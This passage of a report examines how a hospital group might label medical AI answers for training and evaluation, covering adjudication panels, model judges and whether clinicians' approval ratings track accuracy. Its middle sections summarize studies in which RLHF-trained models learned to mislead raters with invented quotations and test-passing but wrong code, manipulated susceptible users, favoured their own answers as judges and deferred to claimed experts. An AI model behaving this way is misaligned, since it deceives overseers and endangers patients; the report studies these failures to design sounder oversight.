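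Delphi rounds are meant to let experts exchange reasons without the social pressure. The experts rate a case anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and rate it again, often two or three times. The reviewer can still mention the lung disease, and nobody knows whether the objection came from a resident or the department head. The method is slow, though, and the experts may still disagree at the end.

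### Blinding and first judgments

With any of these methods, the experts should record their first judgments before seeing anyone else's. The hospital should also hide the user's rating, any automatic verdict and the name of the model that wrote the answer, since a reviewer who knows an answer came from the version about to be released may judge it more leniently. Afrasyab (2026) took these precautions when comparing clinicians with AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, giving the clinicians identical packets that showed neither the model's identity nor the judges' verdicts.

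In trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, site doctors and central reviewers disagree about up to 30% of endoscopies, according to evidence cited by Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*. They disagree mainly because site doctors rate the disease as more severe, perhaps influenced by knowing how ill the patient feels.

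Doctors on site sometimes know relevant facts that aren't in the file. A hospital panel should therefore see the whole conversation and the relevant parts of the patient's record. The physician who asked the question should also be able to add facts, and only their verdict on the answer needs to be hidden from the panel.

### How much a second and third assessor add

Kahan and colleagues calculated what a panel gains from its size. If three assessors each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same case:

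3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel errs 2.8% of the time. If the assessors always make the same mistakes, the panel errs 10% of the time, as often as a single assessor. The table also shows the case in between, using the beta-binomial model from the team's simulations.

| Assessors | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
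| 3 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 10% |

The simulated trials had 1,000 patients each and would detect a real treatment effect 80% of the time if every outcome were labeled correctly. With a single assessor who erred 20% of the time, that chance fell to about 40%. Three assessors raised it to 56% when the correlation between them was 0.1, but added almost nothing when the correlation was 0.9. Even at the low correlation, going from five to seven assessors added less than four percentage points. Because published correlations between assessors are often above 0.5, Kahan and colleagues conclude that using more than three will rarely help much.

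This may underestimate the value of larger panels. The published figures measure how often assessors agree, and accurate assessors agree mostly because they are both right. Suppose half the answers are wrong and two assessors each misjudge 10% of the answers, independently of each other. They will agree 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. To find out whether a third reviewer is worth paying for, the hospital has to check whether its reviewers make the same mistakes, for example on past cases that a biopsy has settled.

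When nobody knows whether site or central assessors are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues recommend a mixed panel of one site assessor and two central ones. If the site assessor errs 20% of the time and the central assessors each err 10% of the time, with independent errors, the panel errs 4.6% of the time.

In the hospital, the user should give the panel facts about the patient but should not have one of its three votes, because users miss too many errors. In the earlier table of 500 rated answers, clinicians approved 40 of the 70 wrong ones, or 57%. A panel of one such user and two reviewers who each miss 10% of wrong answers would miss about 11% of them, which is worse than one reviewer alone.

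Whether reviewers should meet depends on their error rates and how much their errors overlap. In the simulations, discussion helped when it made individual reviewers more accurate, but a small gain in accuracy could be lost if discussion also made their errors much more alike.

### Reviewing only the thumbs-downs

Panels are expensive. Sending them only the answers that users rejected would save money but could add bias. Many trials do something similar by asking the central team to review only the events that site doctors suspect, and Kahan and colleagues found that this usually adds bias.

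Treat a wrong answer as the event and a thumbs-down as the user's suspicion. A correct answer then ends up with the label "wrong" only if the user and the panel both make a mistake. A wrong answer escapes if either of them passes it. If users miss a share *u* of wrong answers and the panel misses a share *v*, with independent errors, the two steps together miss

u + v − uv

which is never less than the panel would miss by reviewing everything. Kahan and colleagues point out the contradiction in this arrangement: it assumes that site doctors can't be trusted when they report an event but can be trusted when they report none.

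In the earlier table, clinicians rejected 60 answers, of which 30 were wrong and 30 correct. A flawless panel that reviewed only those 60 would fix the labels on the 30 correct answers. But the 40 wrong answers that clinicians approved would still be labeled correct, and the hospital would report an error rate of 6% when the true rate was 14%.

Reviewing only the answers that users mark thumbs-down works only if users are very good at spotting errors. Suppose the panel accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and users reject 7% of correct answers, as they do in the table. By the criterion of Kahan and colleagues, this shortcut is then as good as reviewing every answer only if users miss less than about 5% of wrong answers.

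Comparisons between versions can also be misleading. Suppose the old and new versions are both wrong 14% of the time, but the new one is more persuasive, so users reject only 20% of its wrong answers instead of 43%. Thumbs-down review would show the error rate falling from 6% to 2.8%, although the true rate had stayed at 14%.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that doctors at trial sites send the adjudication panel every case except those they can definitely rule out. A thumbs-up can't rule out an error, so the hospital's panel also needs a random sample of approved and unrated answers, weighted to account for each answer's chance of selection.

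### What discussion found in retinal photographs

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google directly compared a vote with a discussion. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, first alone and then together until they agreed on every image. The agreed grades became the reference standard.

Working alone, each specialist found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases whose final grade was moderate or worse. A majority vote of their first grades found 88.1%, and the specialists identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. Each specialist correctly cleared 99% of the other images, so false alarms were rare.

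A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. When their majority grade differed from the reference, the most common reason was that they had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36% of 193 disagreements). Another 20% involved artifacts, such as specks of dust on the lens that look like disease. During their sessions, the retina specialists also found that the official definitions were unclear in places, such as on whether an image with many hemorrhages was moderate or severe. Once they agreed on more precise boundaries, many of their disagreements disappeared. A hospital panel could likewise record the rules it works out, so that later reviewers don't have to argue the same points again.

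These figures probably overstate the discussion's accuracy. The specialists' own final opinion was the reference standard, so the discussion could not be counted wrong. If all three shared a mistaken belief about a type of lesion, they would have agreed on the wrong answer. Krause and colleagues note that a different kind of scan would give a better reference for swelling at the center of the retina, which photographs show only indirectly.

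The adjudicated grades also made the AI model's progress easier to see. The team gave an earlier model sharper images, more training data and a newer design. Its AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the adjudicated grades, and by less against the majority vote. For mild or worse disease, sharper images alone raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but by only about 1% against the majority vote. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm filled at most one pixel in the old images and about seven in the new ones, so the new model could find small lesions that the majority had missed, and those finds counted as errors against the majority vote.

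The panel graded only a small part of the data. The team trained the model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution. Krause and colleagues credit this small set with much of the improvement, but they changed several things at once, so its contribution is unclear. The approach still makes sense for a hospital, which could train a model on cheap labels and use a few hundred adjudicated answers to choose between versions of it.

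### Trials in which panels changed little

In large trials, panels have often not changed the conclusion. Farrant and colleagues cite a 2016 Cochrane review that compared treatment effects based on panels' labels with effects based on site doctors' labels in 47 trials. The combined ratio of the two odds ratios was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04, so on average the panels did not raise or lower the estimates. In POINT, site doctors and adjudicators classified 90.7% of the main events the same way. The drug combination lowered the rate of those events by 25% according to the adjudicators and 24% according to the site doctors.

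In the ADVANCE trial of 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes, the panel's small effect on the results is more surprising because it overruled the site doctors so often. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that site doctors recorded a main outcome, such as a heart attack or kidney damage, in 2,443 patients. The panel confirmed 2,077 of these (85%) and added 48 others. These changes raised the estimated benefit of the blood-pressure treatment only from 8% to 9%, and that of intensive glucose control from 8% to 10%. For glucose control, the site doctors' labels gave nearly the same result as the panel's, even though the doctors knew which patients were receiving the intensive treatment.

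Randomization explains most of this. If the site doctors' mistakes are equally common in both groups, they largely cancel out when researchers divide one group's event rate by the other's. For example, a panel that rejects 15% of the events in each group leaves the ratio unchanged.

Heart failure trials are a partial exception. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) combined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Panels confirmed between 62% and 88% of the hospital stays that site doctors had attributed to heart failure. Using the panels' labels instead of the site doctors' didn't change the estimated treatment effects much overall, but it mattered in PARAGON-HF, a trial of the drug sacubitril/valsartan. The result was borderline with the panel's labels, but nominally positive both with the site doctors'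 labels and when experts reviewed the cases again under less strict criteria.

The panel in that trial may have removed real events. Nearly 92% of its rejections were for inadequate documents, and patients whose hospital stay it had rejected later died at about the same rate as those whose stay it had confirmed. Wandel and colleagues have an interest in this reading, since Novartis employs several of them, sponsored all seven trials and sells the drug. Still, the risk applies to any panel that has to reject whatever it can't document. A hospital should let its reviewers answer "cannot tell", so that they don't mark a correct answer wrong because a pathology report is missing.

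### When a panel is worth its cost

Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate that adjudication costs more than £2,000 for each event it corrects. According to Hata and colleagues, whether a trial needs it depends on how objective the outcome is, how good the site doctors are and how the trial is designed. Deaths don't need a panel, and heart attacks usually don't either. But in PURSUIT, a trial in patients who already had acute heart symptoms, new heart attacks were hard to recognize, and the panel's labels gave a meaningfully different estimate of the treatment effect. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* examined cancer trials in which doctors knew which drug each patient was receiving. It found that local and central estimates of the treatment effect differed slightly for disease progression but not for tumor response.

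By the first two criteria, the hospital can save its panel for questions of judgment. One pharmacist with a reference book can check whether a dose exceeds the maximum. Second and third opinions are worth more when deciding whether a treatment plan is reasonable for a frail patient with three other diseases, because the answer depends much more on judgment.

The hospital differs most from a trial on the third criterion, design. Training uses each label separately, so an error in one label doesn't cancel an error in another as it does in a ratio. If the ADVANCE outcomes had been training data, the labels for 15% of the patients recorded as having an event would have taught the model something the panel considered false. Users also make more errors once a new version has learned to please them, so their errors don't cancel in a comparison between versions either. The trials therefore give good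 reason to skip the panel when blinded experts compare two versions and make the same kinds of errors on both, but much less reason to rely on users' verdicts for training or for measuring progress.

### Rubrics that a panel writes once

A panel can cover far more answers if it decides in advance what a good answer to each question must contain. HealthBench Professional, a test of AI models that OpenAI released in April 2026, works this way (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov et al.). In each of its 525 cases, the tested model has to write the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model. Each case has its own rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the reply.

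*HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, reports that three or more physicians adjudicated every case in three phases. One physician wrote the case with its rubric and rated an answer from 1 to 7, other physicians reviewed the work independently, and a final round of adjudication settled the result. Because the rubric exists before a new model writes its reply, a pleasing reply can't influence the criteria. A long reply could still impress the grader, so the scoring procedure adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

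The hospital could do the same for its most common questions. For acute bronchitis, a panel might require an answer to advise against routine antibiotics, list the signs of pneumonia that would change the advice, and suggest treatment for the symptoms. An answer that only named a drug would fail, even if the physician was grateful for it. This takes a lot of work, but the effort per answer is small for questions that come up every week.

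OpenAI does this on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses and that researchers turn their feedback into rubrics. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians also tested 6,924 conversations before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. About 28 responses failed. If the physicians missed half of the bad ones, the true figure would still be high, at 99.2%, but there would be twice as many bad responses.

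A rubric still needs a grader, usually another model. The original HealthBench used a single AI grader, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked against physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 physician-approved criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a smaller model that physicians supervised. The accuracy of such scores depends on how closely a model's grading matches that of clinicians.

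### Model judges as stand-ins for clinicians

On exam-style questions, the best model judges come close to an individual physician. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected five models' answers to each of 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians labeled the answers without discussion. All ten rated the answers to 200 of the questions. For each of the other 3,600, two physicians rated the answers, and the tenth added a rating when an answer had no majority. This happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, and the extra rating settled 92% of them.

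Nine AI models then labeled the same answers. On the 200 shared questions, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority with a kappa of 0.694. An individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians with a kappa of 0.709. But the physicians and models could all see the flashcard's reference answer, which makes judging much easier than it is for most questions that clinicians ask at work.

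The model judges had two weaknesses that an overall kappa doesn't show. Four of the five models that had also written answers passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Most models also rarely declined to judge. Seven of the nine declined at most 0.51% of answers overall, while the typical physician declined 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% to the hardest. A panel of five models, chosen as the best of all possible combinations, agreed with the physicians no better than Gemini 3 Flash did alone.

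Afrasyab tested a harder judgment, whether an answer shows enough caution. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message, so that a good reply would usually point out that information was missing. Four models replied, and the same models, or equivalents from the same makers, judged the replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 replies.

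The four judges passed between 66% and 84% of the sample, while the two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%, so only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. GPT-5.5 also scored better when it judged itself. It rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident.

Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it looked. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies, and each judge passed between 9 and 17 of those. If the judges' errors had been independent, all four would have passed the same rejected reply only about twice, but they did so eight times. Kahan and colleagues' warning about assessors who share mistakes therefore also applies to models, even when they come from four different companies.

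The sample is small, and some of the prompts were poor tests. Of the 33 different prompts, 14 could still be answered after the deletion, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, where caution about missing facts is irrelevant. But the judges were more lenient on the clinical questions that did lack information, so the poor prompts don't explain their leniency.

A fail from a judge was more informative than a pass. Of the 50 replies, 19 got a fail from at least one judge. The stricter clinician passed only three of those 19, though the other clinician passed nine. A hospital could therefore use several judges and send the panel every reply that at least one of them fails, along with a random sample of the replies they all pass.

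## Do professionals' ratings track accuracy?

Panels and audits take physicians' time, so the hospital group needs to know how much of that work its clinicians' ratings could replace. Professionals' ratings carry information about accuracy. But in the study closest to a direct test, dermatologists saw support for almost half of an AI system's wrong answers. In an earlier experiment, training on approval made errors harder to spot.

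### Raters who were paid to be right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with verifiable answers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of well over 3,000 words, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average). The models are small by today's standards.

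The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters test programs. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

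People then judged work the models had produced before and after training. For reading, the team hired 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which version had produced the work, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

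| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval** | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| **Raters' verdicts that were wrong** | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **Wrong answers that raters accepted** | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so almost none of the extra approval reflected more accurate answers. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

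The raters were making an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Training had made the models better at passing the checks that people make. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed 27% of the official tests and the untrained model's program passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote.

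Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness directly. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Two other papers from the same period help explain the result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed thousands of existing human comparisons and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, although Wen and colleagues point out that the model was prompted to deceive in that part of the work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated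 users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible and behave normally with everyone else. A hospital that spot-checks a few skeptical physicians could miss this kind of problem.

### Specialists know more but have little time

Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill, and they list this as a limitation. A specialist can recognize a wrong dose without looking anything up, while the freelancers had to search a long passage they had never seen. But the freelancers had advantages over a clinician at work. Their pay depended on being right, and they had no prior opinion about the answer.

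*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians ask their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Half of the comparisons took less than 55 seconds, although the average was 2.5 minutes. The preferred answers had a median length of about 4,400 characters and the others about 3,800, so reading both in full would take roughly five minutes. Experts can skim well, but they can't check much in under a minute.

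By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices on the site and explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations praised depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and another tenth mentioned references or up-to-date guidelines. Clinicians may care about accuracy but see no difference in it between most pairs of answers, and so choose on other grounds. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices would learn mostly about other qualities. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong.

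Clinicians tended to prefer answers with more bold text and fewer lists, though correcting for style changed the ranking of the models only slightly. Surprisingly, they preferred GPT-4o to o1, even though OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

HealthBench, OpenAI's May 2025 test of health conversations, ranked those two models in the opposite order, although with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) built it from 5,000 conversations, each with scoring criteria written by physicians. The reversal is only suggestive because the questions differ from those on MedArena, but we would expect it if clinicians' quick choices and their written criteria reward different things.

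HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve on the models' answers. They improved on answers from September 2024 models, but their revisions of answers from April 2025 models scored no higher than the originals. Today's models are much stronger than both sets of models.

Finding a mistake is easier than writing a better answer, so the result doesn't prove that physicians can no longer judge the models. The criteria also reward completeness, which favors a model that can write a long answer in seconds. Still, if the models' answers had contained many errors that physicians could spot and fix, the physicians' versions should have scored higher.

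### Dermatologists tested against verified answers

The closest study to a direct comparison comes from dermatology. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

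Three physicians judged the sources for 192 of the questions. Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three found a source that backed it. The system was right on 92.9% of supported answers and 65.8% of unsupported ones.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged supported** | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| **Judged unsupported** | 25 | 13 | 38 |
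| **Total** | 168 | 24 | 192 |

The physicians' verdicts were informative, since answers the majority judged unsupported were almost five times as likely to be wrong as those it judged supported. But the majority also judged 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) to be supported. Support and correctness matched on 81% of questions, with a kappa of only 0.31. The plain prediction-powered correction would not have helped, because the two differed on 19% of questions and the limit for a system this accurate is about 11%.

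These verdicts differ somewhat from approval ratings, because Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge the sources regardless of whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every item. An ordinary thumbs-up depends more on what the user already thinks. The physicians recorded their own answers first, so the study also shows how well ratings based on those prior views would track accuracy.

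In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's was right, but not both. The system was right in 171 of these (78%). Physicians who gave a thumbs-down whenever the system disagreed with them would have rejected 171 correct answers and at most 92 wrong ones. More generally, as a model becomes more accurate than its expert raters, a larger share of their disagreements with it will be their mistakes, and training on their ratings would pull it back toward what they already believe.

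The physicians did better than this because they were willing to change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's answers. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When the system was wrong and participants had been right, their reading of the sources strongly affected whether they kept their answer. Participants who saw no support for the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23. A hospital that displays sources to help clinicians catch errors should therefore expect some of those sources to make wrong answers more convincing, as the invented quotations did for the freelancers.

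The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the level of support at random, so physicians who saw support for a wrong answer may have been less sure of themselves to begin with. The experiment also used multiple-choice exam questions, which are easier to judge than a treatment plan. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is no longer a leading model, and nobody had trained it on these physicians' ratings. The experiment therefore measures how well specialists judge an ordinary model that hasn't been trained to please them.

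### When the model defers to the expert

Unlike other users, professionals tell the model that they are professionals, and many models then defer to them, which makes the professionals' ratings less reliable.

Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, measured this with questions from medical exams. They asked each question plainly, then repeated it with the suggestion "I think the correct answer is x" for every wrong option. In a third version, the user claimed to be a medical expert before making the suggestion. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with the plain question.

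| Model | Wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestion from a "medical expert" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Christophe and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as resistant, but their results put it close to Kimi K2, which they call highly susceptible. They also calculated a score that subtracts random changes of answer, estimated from how often a model switched to a wrong option the user hadn't suggested. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so most of the loss is real deference.

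In the Qwen3 family, larger models resisted a plain suggestion much better than smaller ones. But when the user claimed expertise, the accuracy of the largest model (235 billion parameters) fell from 91.6% to 66.8%.

This matters for ratings because the model and its rater then make the same error. A physician can catch the assistant's own mistakes but is unlikely to catch one it copied from him. Suppose the hospital's clinicians suggest a wrong answer in 500 of the month's 10,000 questions. If accuracy on those questions falls by 11 points, the assistant gives about 55 more wrong answers, each rated by the clinician who suggested it.

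The wording of the claim made a large difference. When Christophe and colleagues moved the claim into the system prompt, telling the model that it was assisting a medical expert, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.1 points, while DeepSeek V3.1 still lost 9.2. A hospital could put its users' professions in the system prompt, but clinicians will still mention their specialty in their questions.

Some models resist pressure from users. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient spent ten rounds demanding an unnecessary scan, opioid or antibiotic. Each model's instructions included the relevant guideline. Some models gave in every time, and two never did. Across all models, patients with viral sinusitis got an antibiotic in 38% of conversations. The pressure came from patients, not clinicians, so the study doesn't test deference to expertise,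 but it shows that choosing a different model can remove much of the problem before anyone collects a rating.

### Ratings before and after users act

Users may rate an answer differently after experiencing its effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They searched for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message that the user then sends to a former partner.

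The study used 1.5 million conversations to estimate how common such exchanges are. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, was possible in about one conversation in 1,300. The findings about ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Exchanges with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the potential harm involved beliefs, value judgments or actions. Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-ups was below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or moral verdicts, often with regret. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

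That exception applies best to the hospital. Users corrected their ratings when they could feel the consequences, as they did after simulated hindsight in the shopping experiments, but not when the harm was a mistaken belief that nothing had contradicted. A physician who thinks antibiotics cure bronchitis holds that kind of belief.

The evidence is indirect in other respects. The users were members of the public, often in distress. The researchers excluded purely technical conversations from the main sample, and an AI model did the classifying. Anthropic cautions that people who leave feedback may not be typical and that they tend to rate exchanges that stand out. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

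Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the bias carries over to a reward model. For prompts designed to invite harmful replies, they used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 answers and keeping the one rated highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of harmful replies changed little. So a reward model trained on other goals too can avoid the bias in raw thumbs data, though this one didn't correct it.

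### Programmers who felt faster

Programmers are better placed than most professionals to judge an AI tool, because they can run the code it writes. But in 2025 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced programmers could be badly wrong about how much a tool was helping them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

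The developers' impression didn't match the times they had logged themselves, and weeks of experience had barely changed their opinion. Outside experts in economics and machine learning did no better, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both margins of error include zero. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it.

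Workers may well have continued to overestimate their gains after the slowdown ended. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

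These findings show that experts can misjudge a tool's overall effect even when they use it daily and can check each piece of its work. An approval rating of a coding assistant probably reflects how easy the work felt as well as how good the code was. The findings don't show that programmers approve wrong code, because Becker and colleagues measured time and the projects' reviewers kept standards high.

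A fixed task with a measured result avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on users' opinions of the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned a model and had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A hospital could similarly compare two versions of its assistant on a set of cases with known answers.

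### Patients and social media users

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, and their risk of dying during follow-up was 26% higher, after adjustment for health and other differences. Many readers concluded that doctors were giving unnecessary treatment to get good ratings.

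The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Seriously ill patients see their doctors more and may value them more, and a survey can only partly adjust for illness. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the same data and found the link between satisfaction and mortality for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link for deaths that it could have. If care meant to please patients had been killing them, we would expect something closer to the opposite. More than half of the patients also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year. Only one of the five survey questions, whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient, was significantly linked to mortality by itself.

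Glickman and colleagues (2010), by contrast, found that higher satisfaction went with lower mortality among heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals. These conflicting results suggest that patient satisfaction is weak evidence for or against correct treatment. The survey asked patients whether doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and took enough time. Treating their answers as a measure of correct treatment is a mistake, and a developer makes the same mistake by using "did you like this answer?" as a label for accuracy.

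In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed hundreds of Twitter users the posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts largely by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. Users liked its selection slightly better overall, but not its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Professionals' ratings may likewise be roughly right on average, with most of the errors on questions that contain a false premise.

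Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence and the experience of industry experts in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They conclude that ranking by engagement keeps users on a platform, but that adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts keeps even more of them. Platforms thus seem to have a commercial reason to ask users for considered judgments. But these judgments still record users' preferences rather than whether a post is accurate.

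### When a rating is good evidence

Ratings follow accuracy best when users can find out for themselves that an answer is wrong. A programmer can do this when the code crashes, and a physician can when she has already read the record she asked to have summarized. On MedArena, one clinician rejected an answer because it described a feature that the microscope image didn't show, and another rejected one because it cited an article that seemed not to exist. When a user names an error like these, the rejection is already close to an accuracy label.

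Approval is weaker evidence than a specific rejection, because users approve answers they merely find plausible as well as answers they have checked. It is weakest when the user stated a view in the question and the assistant agreed. The hospital can identify many of those cases automatically and leave them out of training until an expert has checked them. It should also be careful with rejections that give no reason. If physicians in the dermatology study had simply trusted their first opinion, most of the answers they rejected would have been correct.

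Nobody has yet measured whether training a model on specialists' ratings makes specialists worse at judging its output. Wen and colleagues found this effect with freelancers and students, and Chanda and colleagues tested specialists but did not measure the effect of training.

A hospital group could do both at once. It would compare its current assistant with a copy trained further on its clinicians' approval ratings, keeping the copy away from live patients. Physicians would work through closed cases, recording their own answer to each before rating the answer of one version, chosen at random. A second physician from the same specialty, who hadn't given an opinion on the case, would rate the same answer under the same time limit. A blinded panel would decide whether that answer was correct. The main measure would be the share of wrong answers that physicians approve, broken down by version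 and by whether the rater had first recorded an answer.

The study needn't be large. Suppose physicians approve 46% of the current version's wrong answers, the share that the dermatologists judged as supported, and that training raises this by 18 points, as it did for the programming students. The study would then need about 116 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If one answer in eight is wrong, the panel has to check about 930 answers per version, or 1,860 in all. At five minutes per answer, a panel member who reads them all would spend about 155 hours.

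If the share of wrong answers that raters approved stayed level after training, the hospital could use approval as a reward and keep only a small audit to watch for change. If the share rose for physicians who had recorded an opinion but not for the second raters, the hospital should have someone else rate the answers. If it rose for both, the hospital should stop using approval to reward correctness.

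## Can outcomes serve as labels in time and without bias?

If training on approval makes clinicians accept more wrong answers, labels based on patient outcomes are the obvious replacement. But outcomes are often late, missing or due to luck, and the assistant's own advice can change them. Each problem has a remedy, though some remedies need far more patients than one hospital group sees.

### Results that are only late

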